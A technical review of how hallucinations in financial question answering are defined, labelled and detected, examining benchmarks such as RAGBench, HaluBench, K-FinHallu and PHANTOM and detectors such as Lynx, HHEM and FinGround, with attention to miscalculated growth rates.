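The calculation-trained model's higher rate of invented currency amounts could have come from the extra training rather than from the calculations, because it had seen 3,500 examples and the prose-trained model only 1,000. To test this, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 prose examples. Its rate was 64.6%, well below the calculation-trained model's 90.8%, and they conclude that the type of training matters more than the amount.

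But on all 27 synthetic texts that Li and Liu inspected, the comparison model repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented amounts. They accept that this makes the 64.6% too low. The 26.2-point gap to the calculation-trained model is measured from that figure, so it must be affected too, although they say it isn't.

The breakdown by type of text also weakens their claim that training on calculations makes invention worse:

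| Summaries with invented currency amounts | Prose-trained | Calculation-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts without amounts | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Synthetic texts with amounts | 47 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Real 10-K texts | 72 of 80 | 62 of 80 |

The whole increase comes from synthetic texts that contain amounts. On real 10-K texts, the calculation-trained model invented currency amounts less often than the prose-trained one.

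The paper's abstract gives the calculation-trained model's rate as 98%, but the results give 90.8%. The paper also reports 5.4% for the released model, but the detailed counts add up to 15 of 240, or 6.25%. These discrepancies are small compared with the jump from about 5% to more than 80%, so the main finding probably holds for this model and this training data.

Li and Liu's result is much weaker evidence about current models answering questions, because they tested one small, old model, mostly on synthetic texts, and only on summaries. Kamble and colleagues' results suggest that models invent more in writing tasks than when answering questions. A question about growth also specifies which figure to give, whereas a model writing a summary can add figures for revenue and cash flow that nobody asked about.

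*Fin-RATE* offers some support for this from question-answering tests. The finance-trained models it tested hallucinated more than the general models, which the paper attributes to guessing missing numbers from familiar financial patterns. One of them, Fin-R1, got 57.48% of the single-section questions right, more than GPT-5 with web search, but only 3.32% of the questions comparing companies. But the finance-trained models were all fairly small, so their size may explain part of the difference.

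## When a wrong calculation is labelled a hallucination

Almost any labelling rule would count an invented figure, such as "USD 3.3 billion", as a hallucination. Rules differ on whether to count a growth rate that a model miscalculates from two real revenue figures, and some don't cover this case. The choice of rule affects a dataset's reported hallucination rate. It also affects hallucination detectors, because developers use the same labels to train and score them.

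### Four rules and four answers

The simplest rule is to count every wrong answer as a hallucination. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) in effect use this rule for their FinanceBench examples, although their written definition is narrower. In *RAGBench*, Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024) count a response as a hallucination unless the documents support every sentence in it. In *K-FinHallu*, Cho and colleagues plant errors in some answers they have already checked and label the altered ones. In *FinReflectKG*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) have annotators accept an answer only if it is correct and both a passage and a machine-extracted fact explicitly support it.

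Suppose a page gives the invented company's revenues, $840 million and $966 million, but no growth rate. The table shows the result of applying each rule to four possible answers. "Silent" means the rule doesn't settle the case.

| Answer | Wrong answer | Unsupported sentence | Planted error | Explicit evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 / 840 = 15% | faithful | faithful | faithful | silent |
| 126 / 966 = 13% (wrong base) | hallucination | silent | silent | hallucination |
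| 126 / 840 = 16% (slip) | hallucination | silent | silent | hallucination |
| 15%, no working | faithful | silent | faithful | silent |

Only the wrong-answer rule settles all four cases. The planted-error rule doesn't cover the 13% and the 16%, because the model made those mistakes itself. If an editor had changed a correct 15% to 13%, the rule would label the 13% a hallucination. The evidence rule excludes both wrong answers, but Kumar and colleagues kept calculations out of their dataset, so they never had to decide whether two revenue figures are explicit evidence for 15%.

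A correct answer can also be labelled a hallucination. For some examples, Cho and colleagues keep the original answer but replace the passages with similar ones that lack the evidence for it.

Any rule about support is hard to apply to the bare 15%, because a judge has to work out where the number came from. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) describe a case where judging went badly even without a calculation. A document gave net cash from operations as $5,641 and $9,108, without showing which figure was for which year, and the question asked for 2023. One model answered "$5,641", which matched the reference answer, and an LLM judge gave it 0.20 out of 1 for faithfulness. Another model gave $9,108 in a full sentence and scored 1.00. Caillaut and colleagues blame the brevity of the first answer, and add that the document doesn't contain enough information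 to support either answer.

They also found that the reference answers in their test sets scored lower for faithfulness than the models' answers, and concluded that the references were poor. They may be right, but a judge that marks down answers that give only a figure would produce the same result.

### RAGBench and its 1%

Friel and colleagues combined 12 existing question sets into RAGBench, which has about 100,000 examples. About 16,000 come from FinQA and 32,000 from TAT-QA, so almost half of RAGBench concerns financial reports. For both sets, they ignored the original answers and had two inexpensive models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, answer each question. They asked the models to use the documents but didn't tell them to use only those.

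GPT-4 then labeled the answers. For each sentence in a response, it had to list the document sentences that supported it and say whether they supported it fully. If the list was empty, the sentence counted as unsupported. Where no particular document sentence could provide the support, GPT-4 could enter a special key instead:

- "general", for transitions and summaries
- "well_known_fact", for a correctly stated fact such as a mathematical formula
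- "numerical_reasoning", for a sentence that does a calculation
- "supported_without_sentence", for a sentence that the documents support only in general, including a statement that they lack the answer

Without the keys, even a correct calculation could count as a hallucination. But the prompt doesn't tell GPT-4 to redo the calculation, and it requires only well-known facts, not numerical reasoning, to be correct. So a model might fail for writing "growth is the change divided by the later value" but pass if it simply divided by 966. GPT-4 could still detect the mistake, since it had to explain each verdict step by step.

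Friel and colleagues also checked GPT-4's labels for consistency. If GPT-4 called a response supported but listed no support for one of its sentences, they sent the example back to GPT-4, up to three times. This check wouldn't catch a wrong division, because GPT-4 lists "numerical_reasoning" as the support for a calculation, so the list isn't empty. Fewer than 2% of examples still had conflicting labels after the retries, mostly because of partly supported sentences, which the researchers counted as hallucinations.

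GPT-4 labeled about 1% of the answers in each of the two financial sets as hallucinated, compared with 12% to 16% in the three sets with the highest rates.

### How many answers were wrong

The two models almost certainly got far more than 1% of the FinQA questions wrong. In DocFinQA, which reuses FinQA's questions, Reddy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the relevant passage, and it answered 67.5% correctly. Searches found no FinQA score for Claude 3 Haiku. On *FinanceMath* (2023), a harder set that requires more financial knowledge, it was roughly as good as GPT-3.5:

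| FinanceMath accuracy | Written reasoning | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.1% | 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.6% | 34.3% |

If both models got 32.5% of the FinQA questions wrong, RAGBench contains more than 5,000 wrong FinQA answers. GPT-4 labeled only about 160 FinQA answers as hallucinated. Even if all of those were wrong, GPT-4 would have labeled the other 97% of wrong answers as supported.

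This comparison is rough because Reddy and colleagues used a different prompt, and some of the errors they counted were probably format mismatches or mistakes in FinQA's gold answers. But even if only half of the errors were real, GPT-4 would still have labeled about 94% of the wrong answers as supported.

GPT-4 may have done its job adequately, since Friel and colleagues set out to measure adherence, and an answer that divides 126 by 966 does take its inputs from the filing. The 1% is misleading only if someone reads it as an error rate.

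### A check against a car manual

Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's hallucination labels with human ones on DelucionQA, a set of questions about the manual for the 2023 Jeep Gladiator. People had marked each sentence of the answers as supported, conflicted or neither. GPT-4 agreed with them on 76% of the answers. The researchers then removed every answer that contained a "neither" sentence, because many of those sentences were filler, such as "Here are the steps:", or said that information was missing. Agreement on the remaining 421 answers was 93%. The paper's main text reports the 93%, and the 76% appears only in an appendix.

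The removal may be reasonable for a car manual, but it makes the check less relevant to growth rates. A filing that gives two revenues neither states nor denies a growth rate of 15%, so a person might well mark a calculated figure as "neither". Questions about a car manual also rarely require division. In a further check, GPT-4 ranked simulated systems by how often their answers were supported. Its rankings were close to the intended ones, but those questions came from general-knowledge datasets. The paper reports no human check of the labels for FinQA or TAT-QA.

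### What the AUROC scores measure

Friel and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to test four detectors. One was GPT-3.5 with the same labeling prompt. RAGAS and TruLens are toolkits that also prompt a language model to judge support. The fourth was DeBERTa, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on RAGBench's training examples. The table shows how often each detector ranked a random hallucinated answer as more suspect than a random supported one (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing:

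| Detector | FinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| RAGAS | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| TruLens | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The scores measure agreement with GPT-4's labels, and DeBERTa was the only model trained on those labels. It could have learned patterns in GPT-4's labeling, whether or not they had anything to do with the arithmetic. Its lead therefore may not show that a small trained model can catch financial errors that larger prompted ones miss.

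The scores are also based on very few hallucinations. FinQA's test portion has about 2,200 answers, and 1% of that is about 22. The difference between 0.53 and 0.57 is therefore too small to be meaningful, though the difference between 0.57 and 0.81 is too large to be chance.

A perfect checker of calculations would not do much better than DeBERTa on this test. Suppose that 32.5% of the FinQA answers are wrong, that the checker flags all of them, and that they include every answer GPT-4 labeled as hallucinated. The checker would rank those above all the correct answers, but it would tie them with the other wrong answers, which GPT-4 labeled as supported and which make up about 32% of the supported group. Ties count as half, so the checker's AUROC would be:

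1 − 0.32 / 2 = 0.84

The test would penalize the checker for flagging the 13%, because GPT-4's label says that nothing is wrong with it.

### HaluBench and the training of Lynx

Ravi and colleagues work mainly at Patronus AI, which created FinanceBench. Their benchmark, HaluBench, has about 15,000 examples, of which 10,000 are general-knowledge questions from an older dataset and 1,000 come from FinanceBench. Half of the FinanceBench examples keep the gold answer. For the other half, the researchers asked GPT-4o to change the gold answer subtly so that it was wrong but still looked valid. Most FinanceBench questions come from templates for ratios and other calculated measures, so many of the altered answers are probably incorrect calculation results.

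This doesn't fit the paper's own definition, under which an incorrect answer can still be faithful if it is consistent with the document. Suppose the question asks how fast the invented company's total revenue grew, and the answer gives Division A's growth rate, 25.0%. The page supports that figure, so the answer is arguably faithful by that definition. But if GPT-4o had written 25.0% in place of 15.0%, HaluBench would have included the answer as a hallucination.

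In one published example, the question is what PepsiCo's fixed asset turnover (revenue divided by average fixed assets) was in 2018, to two decimal places. The answer labelled a hallucination is "3.7%". PepsiCo's revenue was $64.661 billion, so a ratio of 3.7 would imply fixed assets of about $17.5 billion, while 3.7% would imply about $1.7 trillion. The number is therefore probably right, apart from the missing second decimal place, and the planted error is the percent sign. Some of the graders described earlier would have accepted the answer, treating the percent sign as a formatting difference.

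Annotators checked 50 FinanceBench examples and agreed with 90% of the labels, the lowest share among the four datasets they sampled. Ravi and colleagues then had people label all the FinanceBench examples and used those labels for scoring.

The researchers trained Lynx, a detector with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to recognize such errors. Its training data included written explanations as well as labels. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and when an answer had been altered, the researchers told it what the change was. GPT-4o could therefore explain why 13% was wrong without calculating the correct figure, 15%. Lynx's prompt doesn't mention calculation. It includes the rule that an answer "must not offer new information beyond the context", so a strict reader could reject any growth rate that the filing doesn't print.

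It isn't clear whether Lynx was trained on FinanceBench. The Lynx paper's introduction lists FinanceBench among the sources of training data, but its methods section lists 600 examples each from RAGTruth, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, none of which is about finance. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) follows the introduction, so it leaves out Lynx's FinanceBench results. The methods section is probably right, because it is more specific and its numbers add up to the stated total of 2,400. In that case, Lynx's FinanceBench score shows how well it handles an unfamiliar subject.

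| Detector | Accuracy on HaluBench's FinanceBench examples |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.2% |
| Lynx 70B | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, before Lynx training | 72.7% |
| Lynx 8B | 72.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, before Lynx training | 55.0% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were both more accurate than Lynx 70B on this task, although the paper says that Lynx 70B was the most accurate on every task. The training still helped, especially for the small model, which had barely done better than guessing before it.

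*From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) retested Lynx 8B and got a similar FinanceBench score, 74.3%. On DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, Lynx scored 64.8%, compared with 77.8% in the original paper. The two papers may have used different samples or versions of DROP. If they used the same ones, Lynx is weaker on calculations than the original paper suggests. Patronus AI's *Research paper* page says the company has retired Lynx as a product, but other researchers still use it for comparison.

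### K-FinHallu's swapped figures

K-FinHallu contains conversations about documents from a Korean financial regulator and a consumer agency, not company filings. GPT-4o wrote conversations in which a known passage supported every answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then made small changes to some of the answers, and human annotators reviewed the test examples. The test set has 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated examples. Like PHANTOM, an earlier benchmark for long financial documents, K-FinHallu covers only whether answers are faithful to the supplied text.

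One kind of planted error is a "Number Error", in which the editing model replaces a rate, date or limit with a plausible alternative or a conflicting figure from the passage. For the invented company, it might change revenue of $840 million to $870 million. No category covers a wrong formula or a mistake in division.

A planted error can also look different from a real one. If an answer includes its working and an editor changes only the result, the line will read "126 / 840 = 13%", which contradicts itself. A model that uses the wrong base writes "126 / 966 = 13%", which is internally consistent. A detector could learn to catch planted errors by looking for contradictions and still miss real ones.

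Cho and colleagues also examined errors from a financial chatbot already in use and confirmed 224 hallucinations. Only 22 were number errors, compared with 73 fabricated details and 65 answers given without the necessary evidence. They don't report whether any of the 22 came from a calculation.

The strongest models detected the planted errors fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.860 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.823 for GPT-5 and 0.733 for GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that are flagged. Since half of the examples are hallucinations, flagging every answer would score 0.67. Larger models in the Qwen3 family missed fewer number errors than smaller ones, but they were hardly better at detecting when one financial term had replaced another.

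### Printed figures only

Kumar and colleagues' dataset comes from the 10-Ks of large US companies for fiscal 2024. Software extracted facts from each page as triplets, such as one linking Procter & Gamble to guidance of 4% for the year. A language model, Qwen3-235B, received the page and a few triplets, wrote questions and answers, and cited the triplet and lines of text behind each answer. One of nine AI researchers and engineers then checked each answer. They accepted 513 of the 755 answers in the final dataset and labeled the other 242 (32%) as hallucinated. Kumar and colleagues chose only pages on which an LLM judge had already found a problem, so the 32% doesn't estimate how often the model hallucinates on 10-K pages in general.

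The prompt for writing questions includes the rule "No inference, no computation, no filling-in". The dataset can therefore include a growth rate that the company printed, but it shouldn't include one that the model had to work out. Kumar and colleagues list complex calculations as future work.

The annotation rules are strict about units. If the page gives figures "in millions" and the answer is "966", the annotator rejects it. If the extract is missing the line that gives the units, the annotator must also reject "$966 million", even if that is the true figure. An answer also fails if its triplet contains an incorrect value, so an extraction error can cause a correct answer to be labelled a hallucination.

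Kumar and colleagues tested detectors with the text alone and with the triplets added. The first row shows what a detector would score if it accepted every answer:

| Detector | F1, text only | F1, with triplets | AUROC, text only | AUROC, with triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.722 | 0.550 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.718 | 0.547 |
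| Vectara's classifier | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.675 | 0.613 |
| Lynx 8B | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.657 | 0.556 |
| Qwen text similarity | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.650 | 0.644 |

The paper highlights F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.86, apparently calculated with grounded answers as the positive class. Because 68% of the answers are grounded, labelling every answer as grounded would give an F1 of 2 × 0.68 / 1.68, or 0.81. The best detector scores about five points higher, and most of that advantage disappears with the triplets. AUROC is more informative here, and by that measure even the best judge is only moderately useful.

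The text-only detectors were also judged unfairly, because some labels came from faulty triplets that they weren't given. When given the triplets, the LLM judges tended to rely on them over the text, even when the two disagreed. The similarity method was the least affected. It compares the answer with each line of the page, which works well for copied figures but would help little with a calculated 15% that appears on no line.

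### Whether the word should cover arithmetic

Several classifications of hallucinations include calculation errors. *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that interpret images, lists them among "reasoning-level" hallucinations, along with invalid inferences and misunderstood questions. The field's main division is between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, and researchers disagree about where calculation errors belong. *FG-PRM* (2024), which classifies hallucinations in mathematical reasoning, calls them extrinsic, whereas Zhang and colleagues call errors with financial tables intrinsic.

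The best argument for counting wrong calculations as hallucinations is that readers can't tell from a plain "Revenue grew by 13%" that the figure needs checking. Someone who buys a hallucination detector for financial reports would expect it to catch that error. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as overconfident, plausible falsehoods, and a wrong figure of 13% fits. But if a model mixes up millions and billions and reports growth of 114,900%, the result is just as false but hardly plausible, so the larger mistake might not count as a hallucination under their description.

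*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests practical calculations, by contrast counts calculation slips separately from hallucinations. It reports that hallucinations and refusals together made up at most 1% of cases. That figure is low partly because of the classification. Counting every slip as a hallucination would have brought the hallucination rate close to the error rate. The figure may also be low because, as the paper suggests, problems with a single checkable answer leave little room for invention.

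Division errors and invented figures need different fixes, and a single hallucination rate doesn't show a developer which problem to fix. It is more useful to report how many answers are wrong and, separately, how many lack support in the filing. Evaluators can then count a wrong growth rate as an error without having to agree on whether it is also unsupported.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test that could distinguish some kinds of calculation error while still calling them all hallucinations. They define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, whatever its cause, and then reword the question about ten times without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. A slip that turned 15% into 16%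 would probably count as a semantic illusion, because the model would get at least one version right. If a model always calculated growth by dividing by the later year's figure, it would fail every time, and the error would count as a confabulation unless the model expressed uncertainty.

In one study, existing remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. But the study's test was designed for knowledge that a model has stored, so it may not work as well for calculations from a page the model is given.

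Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had.

For K-FinHallu, Cho and colleagues collected 808 answers without planted errors from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An LLM judge and a keyword search found 282 hallucinations, of which 189 were refusals to answer questions whose answers were in the passages. K-FinHallu counts such refusals as hallucinations, but under Kim and colleagues' definition they would be expressions of uncertainty, and the total would fall by two thirds.

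## How well detectors catch wrong growth rates

A detector normally judges an answer without seeing the gold answer. It gets the question, the page and a statement such as "Revenue grew by 13%". If the page gives only the invented company's two revenues, neither 13% nor the correct 15.0% appears on it. The detector must subtract and divide to find that 13% is wrong, and only one common kind of detector is sure to attempt this calculation.

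### What each kind of detector does with 13%

An entailment classifier is a small model that estimates whether one text supports another. Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), for example, compares the page with the answer and returns a score from 0 to 1. Vectara recommends 0.5 as the threshold for calling an answer consistent, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The classifier doesn't write out intermediate steps, so it would have to do the division in a single pass, which much larger models struggle to do. It probably relies on the wording instead. The page is about revenue, revenue rose, and 13% and 15% are both believable increases, so these cues don't distinguish one figure from the other.

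A span detector marks the unsupported words within an answer. Ideally it would mark only the incorrect "13%", which would show the reader where to look. But it usually scores each word without writing out the calculation, so it has the same difficulty with division, and it might mark a correct "15%" because that figure isn't in the filing either. A detector with a good overall score may not mark the right words. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a medical test in which detectors with competitive scores didn't reliably locate the error.

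An LLM judge can write out (966 − 840) / 840 before it gives a verdict, or run code if it has the tools. But if the prompt asks only for a score, the judge has to do the division without writing out the steps, like the classifier. Lynx, the detector that Ravi and colleagues trained, is an LLM judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict.

SelfCheckGPT asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning, without using the filing. It should catch an occasional slip, because the other answers will probably be the correct 15%. It is much weaker against consistent mistakes. If a model divides by the later revenue nine times in ten, the chance that five further answers all repeat the mistake is 0.9^5, or 59%.

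The last kind of detector recalculates the figure from the filing. Guo and colleagues' system, FinGround, finds the two revenues in the table, calculates growth of 15.0% and rejects 13%.

| Detector | What it compares | Does it divide? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | the answer with the page | not in writing |
| Span detector | each word of the answer with the page | not in writing |
| LLM judge | the answer with the page, often with reasoning | sometimes |
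| Repeated answers | the model's answers with one another | no, though each new answer may include a division |
| Recalculation | the answer with a figure calculated from the filing | yes |

### Detectors on GPT-4o's FinQA answers

In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), Ashish Sardana tested five detectors on six datasets, two of them financial. GPT-4o answered the questions from FinQA, one of the financial datasets. Sardana counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so a growth rate calculated from the wrong base counts even if its inputs are on the page. Sardana published the FinQA portion, about 1,660 rows, on Hugging Face.

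Three of the detectors, HHEM, Lynx 70B and Prometheus 2, were specially trained models. Prometheus 2 learned from graded answers to score responses on a five-point scale. The fourth detector was a plain LLM judge. The fifth was Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which asks a language model to assess the answer, compares several sampled answers, and adds measures based on probabilities. Sardana ran TLM and the plain judge on GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model.

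TLM and the plain judge were the best at ranking wrong FinQA answers as more suspect than right ones. They also came first on FinanceBench, though that comparison did not include Lynx. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, TLM came first and the judge second, while HHEM and Prometheus were of little use. The study charts its AUROC results without printing the values, so the size of the lead on FinQA is uncertain.

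Sardana suggests that the trained models may not understand FinQA's complicated questions as well as OpenAI's model does. That may be part of the reason, but HHEM was also trained for a different task, checking whether a text supports a statement. If GPT-4o answered a question about growth in total revenue with Division A's growth, HHEM could reasonably rate the answer as consistent with the page, and the test would count that as a miss.

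Cleanlab had a stake in the result, because TLM, which came first, is its own product. The version of the study on Cleanlab's blog lists Jonas Mueller as a co-author, and Cleanlab's *The Team* describes Mueller as a co-founder and chief scientist. Sardana isn't on that page but published the FinQA dataset under Cleanlab's name, and NVIDIA's author page *Ashish Sardana* lists an article by Sardana on preventing hallucinations with TLM. The plain judge's good result is more credible, because Cleanlab had no reason to favor a free alternative. It also fits the results of Ravi and colleagues, whose own Lynx 70B was less accurate than GPT-4o on FinanceBench.

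Even a judge with a high AUROC can't be used until someone chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. The small judge that Guan and colleagues tested rejected about two thirds of the correct answers in FinQA and TAT-QA. A judge that ranks answers fairly well could still do that if its threshold were too strict.

### PHANTOM and the length of an answer

Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built *PHANTOM* to test detectors on long financial documents. They took passages of about 500 tokens from four kinds of SEC filing, including 10-Ks and proxy statements. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each question, and people checked a subset. The researchers then added more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, with the original passage at the beginning, middle or end. Detectors did worse as the documents grew longer. Training a small model on PHANTOM's examples made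 it much better at detection.

Some of that improvement could have come from a flaw in the examples. Chen, Zhu and Wang compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that the hallucinated ones were more than twice as long:

| Length in words | Hallucinated | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.5 | 35.0 |
| Shortest | 28 | 1 |
| 25th percentile | 55 | 2 |
| Median | 67 | 25 |
| 75th percentile | 88 | 55 |

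About three quarters of the hallucinated answers in PHANTOM have at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the faithful ones have at most 55. A detector that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would be right about 75% of the time without using the filing. It would accept "Revenue grew by 13%", which has four words. The shortest hallucinated answer in PHANTOM has at least 28.

Detectors can also use overlap with the filing's wording. In the median faithful answer, 54.5% of three-word sequences also appear in the source, compared with 33.8% in the median hallucinated one. Relying on overlap could make detectors more likely to flag calculated figures, which the source often doesn't print. Checking whether an answer contains a number barely helps, since 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones do.

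### Detection by type of error

Ji and colleagues classified 81.3% of the hallucinations in PHANTOM as one type, misrepresentation of the source. To see which errors detectors miss, Chen, Zhu and Wang took 454 PHANTOM questions and had a language model attempt nine types of hallucination for each, such as a wrong number, a wrong period or an invented regulation. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable attempts had worked.

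An LLM judge then checked all of the answers and correctly classified 80.2% as hallucinated or not. An improved version classified 95.6% correctly with a two-stage prompt, in which it first decides whether the answer is a hallucination and only then names the type.

For number errors, the original judge missed 27 of the 400 confirmed hallucinations (6.8%). The improved judge was 98.9% accurate, which suggests a miss rate of about 1.1%. That isn't strictly a miss rate, because the accuracy figure corresponds to 449 of all 454 attempts, including 54 that had failed to produce a hallucination.

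These low miss rates may not apply to wrong growth rates. The number errors were typically made by replacing one figure in an answer of about 50 words. If the original figure is on the page, a judge can catch the replacement by looking it up. A growth rate calculated from the wrong base might fit better under "reasoning errors", and the original judge missed 38.2% of those.

The improved judge also had the correct answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have. According to the paper's description of the method, it assesses each answer against the correct one, the question and the source. Given a correct answer of 15.0%, it can reject 13% without doing any division. The paper doesn't say whether the original judge had the correct answer too. If it didn't, some of the improvement from 80.2% to 95.6% may come from having the correct answer rather than from the two stages.

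In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), models detected altered financial news much better when they could compare it with the original. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MFMDQwen*, used the same texts without the originals. Qwen2.5-72B classified 55.1% of them correctly and Llama 3.3 70B 52.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The 95.6% score is also less impressive because the error-type study contains few good answers, and those are failed attempts to produce a hallucination rather than ordinary correct answers. Of the 4,085 attempts, 3,654 were confirmed hallucinations, so a detector that flagged everything would score 89.4% against those labels, well above the original judge's 80.2%. The paper gives no false positive rate for either version of the judge.

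Its detailed results don't always match either. One table lists the original judge's accuracy on errors about dates and periods as 100%, while another lists a miss rate of 11.1% for the same errors. The two tables match on number errors.

### A deficit that grew by 38.39%

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a detector of their own, also called MFMDQwen, and one of its mistakes involved a growth rate. The example comes from FinDVer, a dataset of true and false claims about companies' financial reports. The claim is that a company's working capital deficit, the amount by which its short-term debts exceed its short-term assets, grew by approximately 38.33% between March and December 2023. The report gives the deficit as $84,255 at the start and $116,603 at the end:

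(116,603 − 84,255) / 84,255 = 32,348 / 84,255 = 0.3839 = 38.39%

FinDVer labels the claim "refuted", but MFMDQwen accepted it, which Liu, Wang and colleagues present as a failure of arithmetic. However, the claimed figure of 38.33% is only 0.06 percentage points too low, or 0.16% of the true value, and the claim includes the word "approximately". The figure would count as correct even under the strictest tolerance described earlier, 0.2%. A detector that did the division perfectly could therefore also accept the claim and be scored as wrong on FinDVer.

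A second example, also labeled "refuted" in FinDVer, is a better test. The claim is that the toolmaker Kennametal had an operating margin of 7.4% for the six months to December 2023. To check it, a detector has to find the six-month figures for sales and operating income in a table that covers several periods, then divide operating income by sales. MFMDQwen accepted this claim as well.

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained MFMDQwen from Qwen3-8B, but the training didn't improve its results on FinDVer. MFMDQwen classified 70.0% of 140 claims correctly, while Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, or 80.7% when it reasoned before answering. The best general model, a larger Qwen3 that also reasoned first, scored 85.7%. MFMDQwen got only seven fewer claims right than Qwen3-8B without reasoning, but 22 fewer than the best model. Its training data included 554 FinDVer claims, but most of the data concerned other kinds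 of misinformation, such as Chinese social media posts, which probably did little for the model's arithmetic.

### Alarms about correct accounts

A detector must also avoid flagging correct figures, which the error-type study could barely test. Panda (2026) measured this directly in *FINVERBENCH*, which tests whether a model can tell if a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement are consistent with one another. Panda took figures from the 10-Ks of 43 large US companies and made copies with one figure changed by 0.5% to 20%. The main comparison used the 43 original sets and 62 altered ones.

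Fourteen models completed the test. Nine of them flagged at least 95% of the clean sets as wrong, and seven of those nine flagged every one:

| Model or method | Altered sets flagged | Clean sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 51.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
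| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 rested on real differences between the figures shown, not on poor arithmetic. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with the $35.0 billion shown for total current assets. The test used shortened statements that left out other current assets. The model's sum was correct, so a calculator would not have prevented the false alarm.

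The same could happen with growth rates if a page lists only some of a company's divisions. A detector might add up the listed divisions, calculate a different growth rate and reject the correct one.

The prompt probably caused some of the false alarms. It listed relationships to check, including simplified sums, and a model could easily take the list to mean that the visible items must add up to the total. Panda acknowledges this and doesn't treat the results as a general ranking of the models. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set with two other prompts, but Panda didn't try those prompts on the other models.

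Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score needs some caution too. A 0.5% error turned $532 million into $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79.0% of the errors, still without a false alarm. Only 43 sets were clean, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 8%. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged every clean set.

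The fixed rules check 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. On the full collection of 1,942 altered sets, they caught 52.8% of the errors with no false alarms. When Panda extended the list to 30 relationships, the rules caught every error but also flagged every clean set.

The rules caught only 14.2% of the errors in comparisons between years, the category closest to growth rates. A rule can find a wrong figure only if another figure on the page contradicts it. The previous year's revenue may appear only once in a set of statements, so no other figure would contradict a wrong value.

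*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find errors in other kinds of financial document, using a collection of more than 900 documents from 2025 that covered nine kinds of financial work. Models including GPT-4o struggled, especially with the most complex cases. Training on the task significantly improved the weaker models, which suggests that special training can help when it closely matches the job.

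### Recalculating each claim

Guo and colleagues designed FinGround to recalculate any calculated figure in an answer. It first splits the answer into separate claims and sorts them into six types. Their example of a comparative claim is "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year", and their example of a computational claim is "Gross margin was 62.4%". The system checks both types by calculation. For computational claims, it picks from a library of 47 formulas and accepts the claim if the stated figure is within 0.5% of the recalculated one.

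This approach can catch a wrong base because the formula comes from the library. NumTrace's check reruns the model's own formula, so it would pass "126 / 966 = 13%" despite the wrong base.

Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which they split into 4,847 claims. Of the computational claims, 28.4% were hallucinated, the highest rate of any type, followed by comparative claims at 22.1%. The table gives the paper's F1 scores for detecting these hallucinations, where reported. FActScore also splits answers into claims, but it uses a language model to check each one against the text, without a set formula.

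| Detector | All claims | Comparative | Computational |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 72.8 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| HHEM | 76.3 | | |
| FActScore | 76.7 | | 58.4 |
| FinGround | 91.4 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
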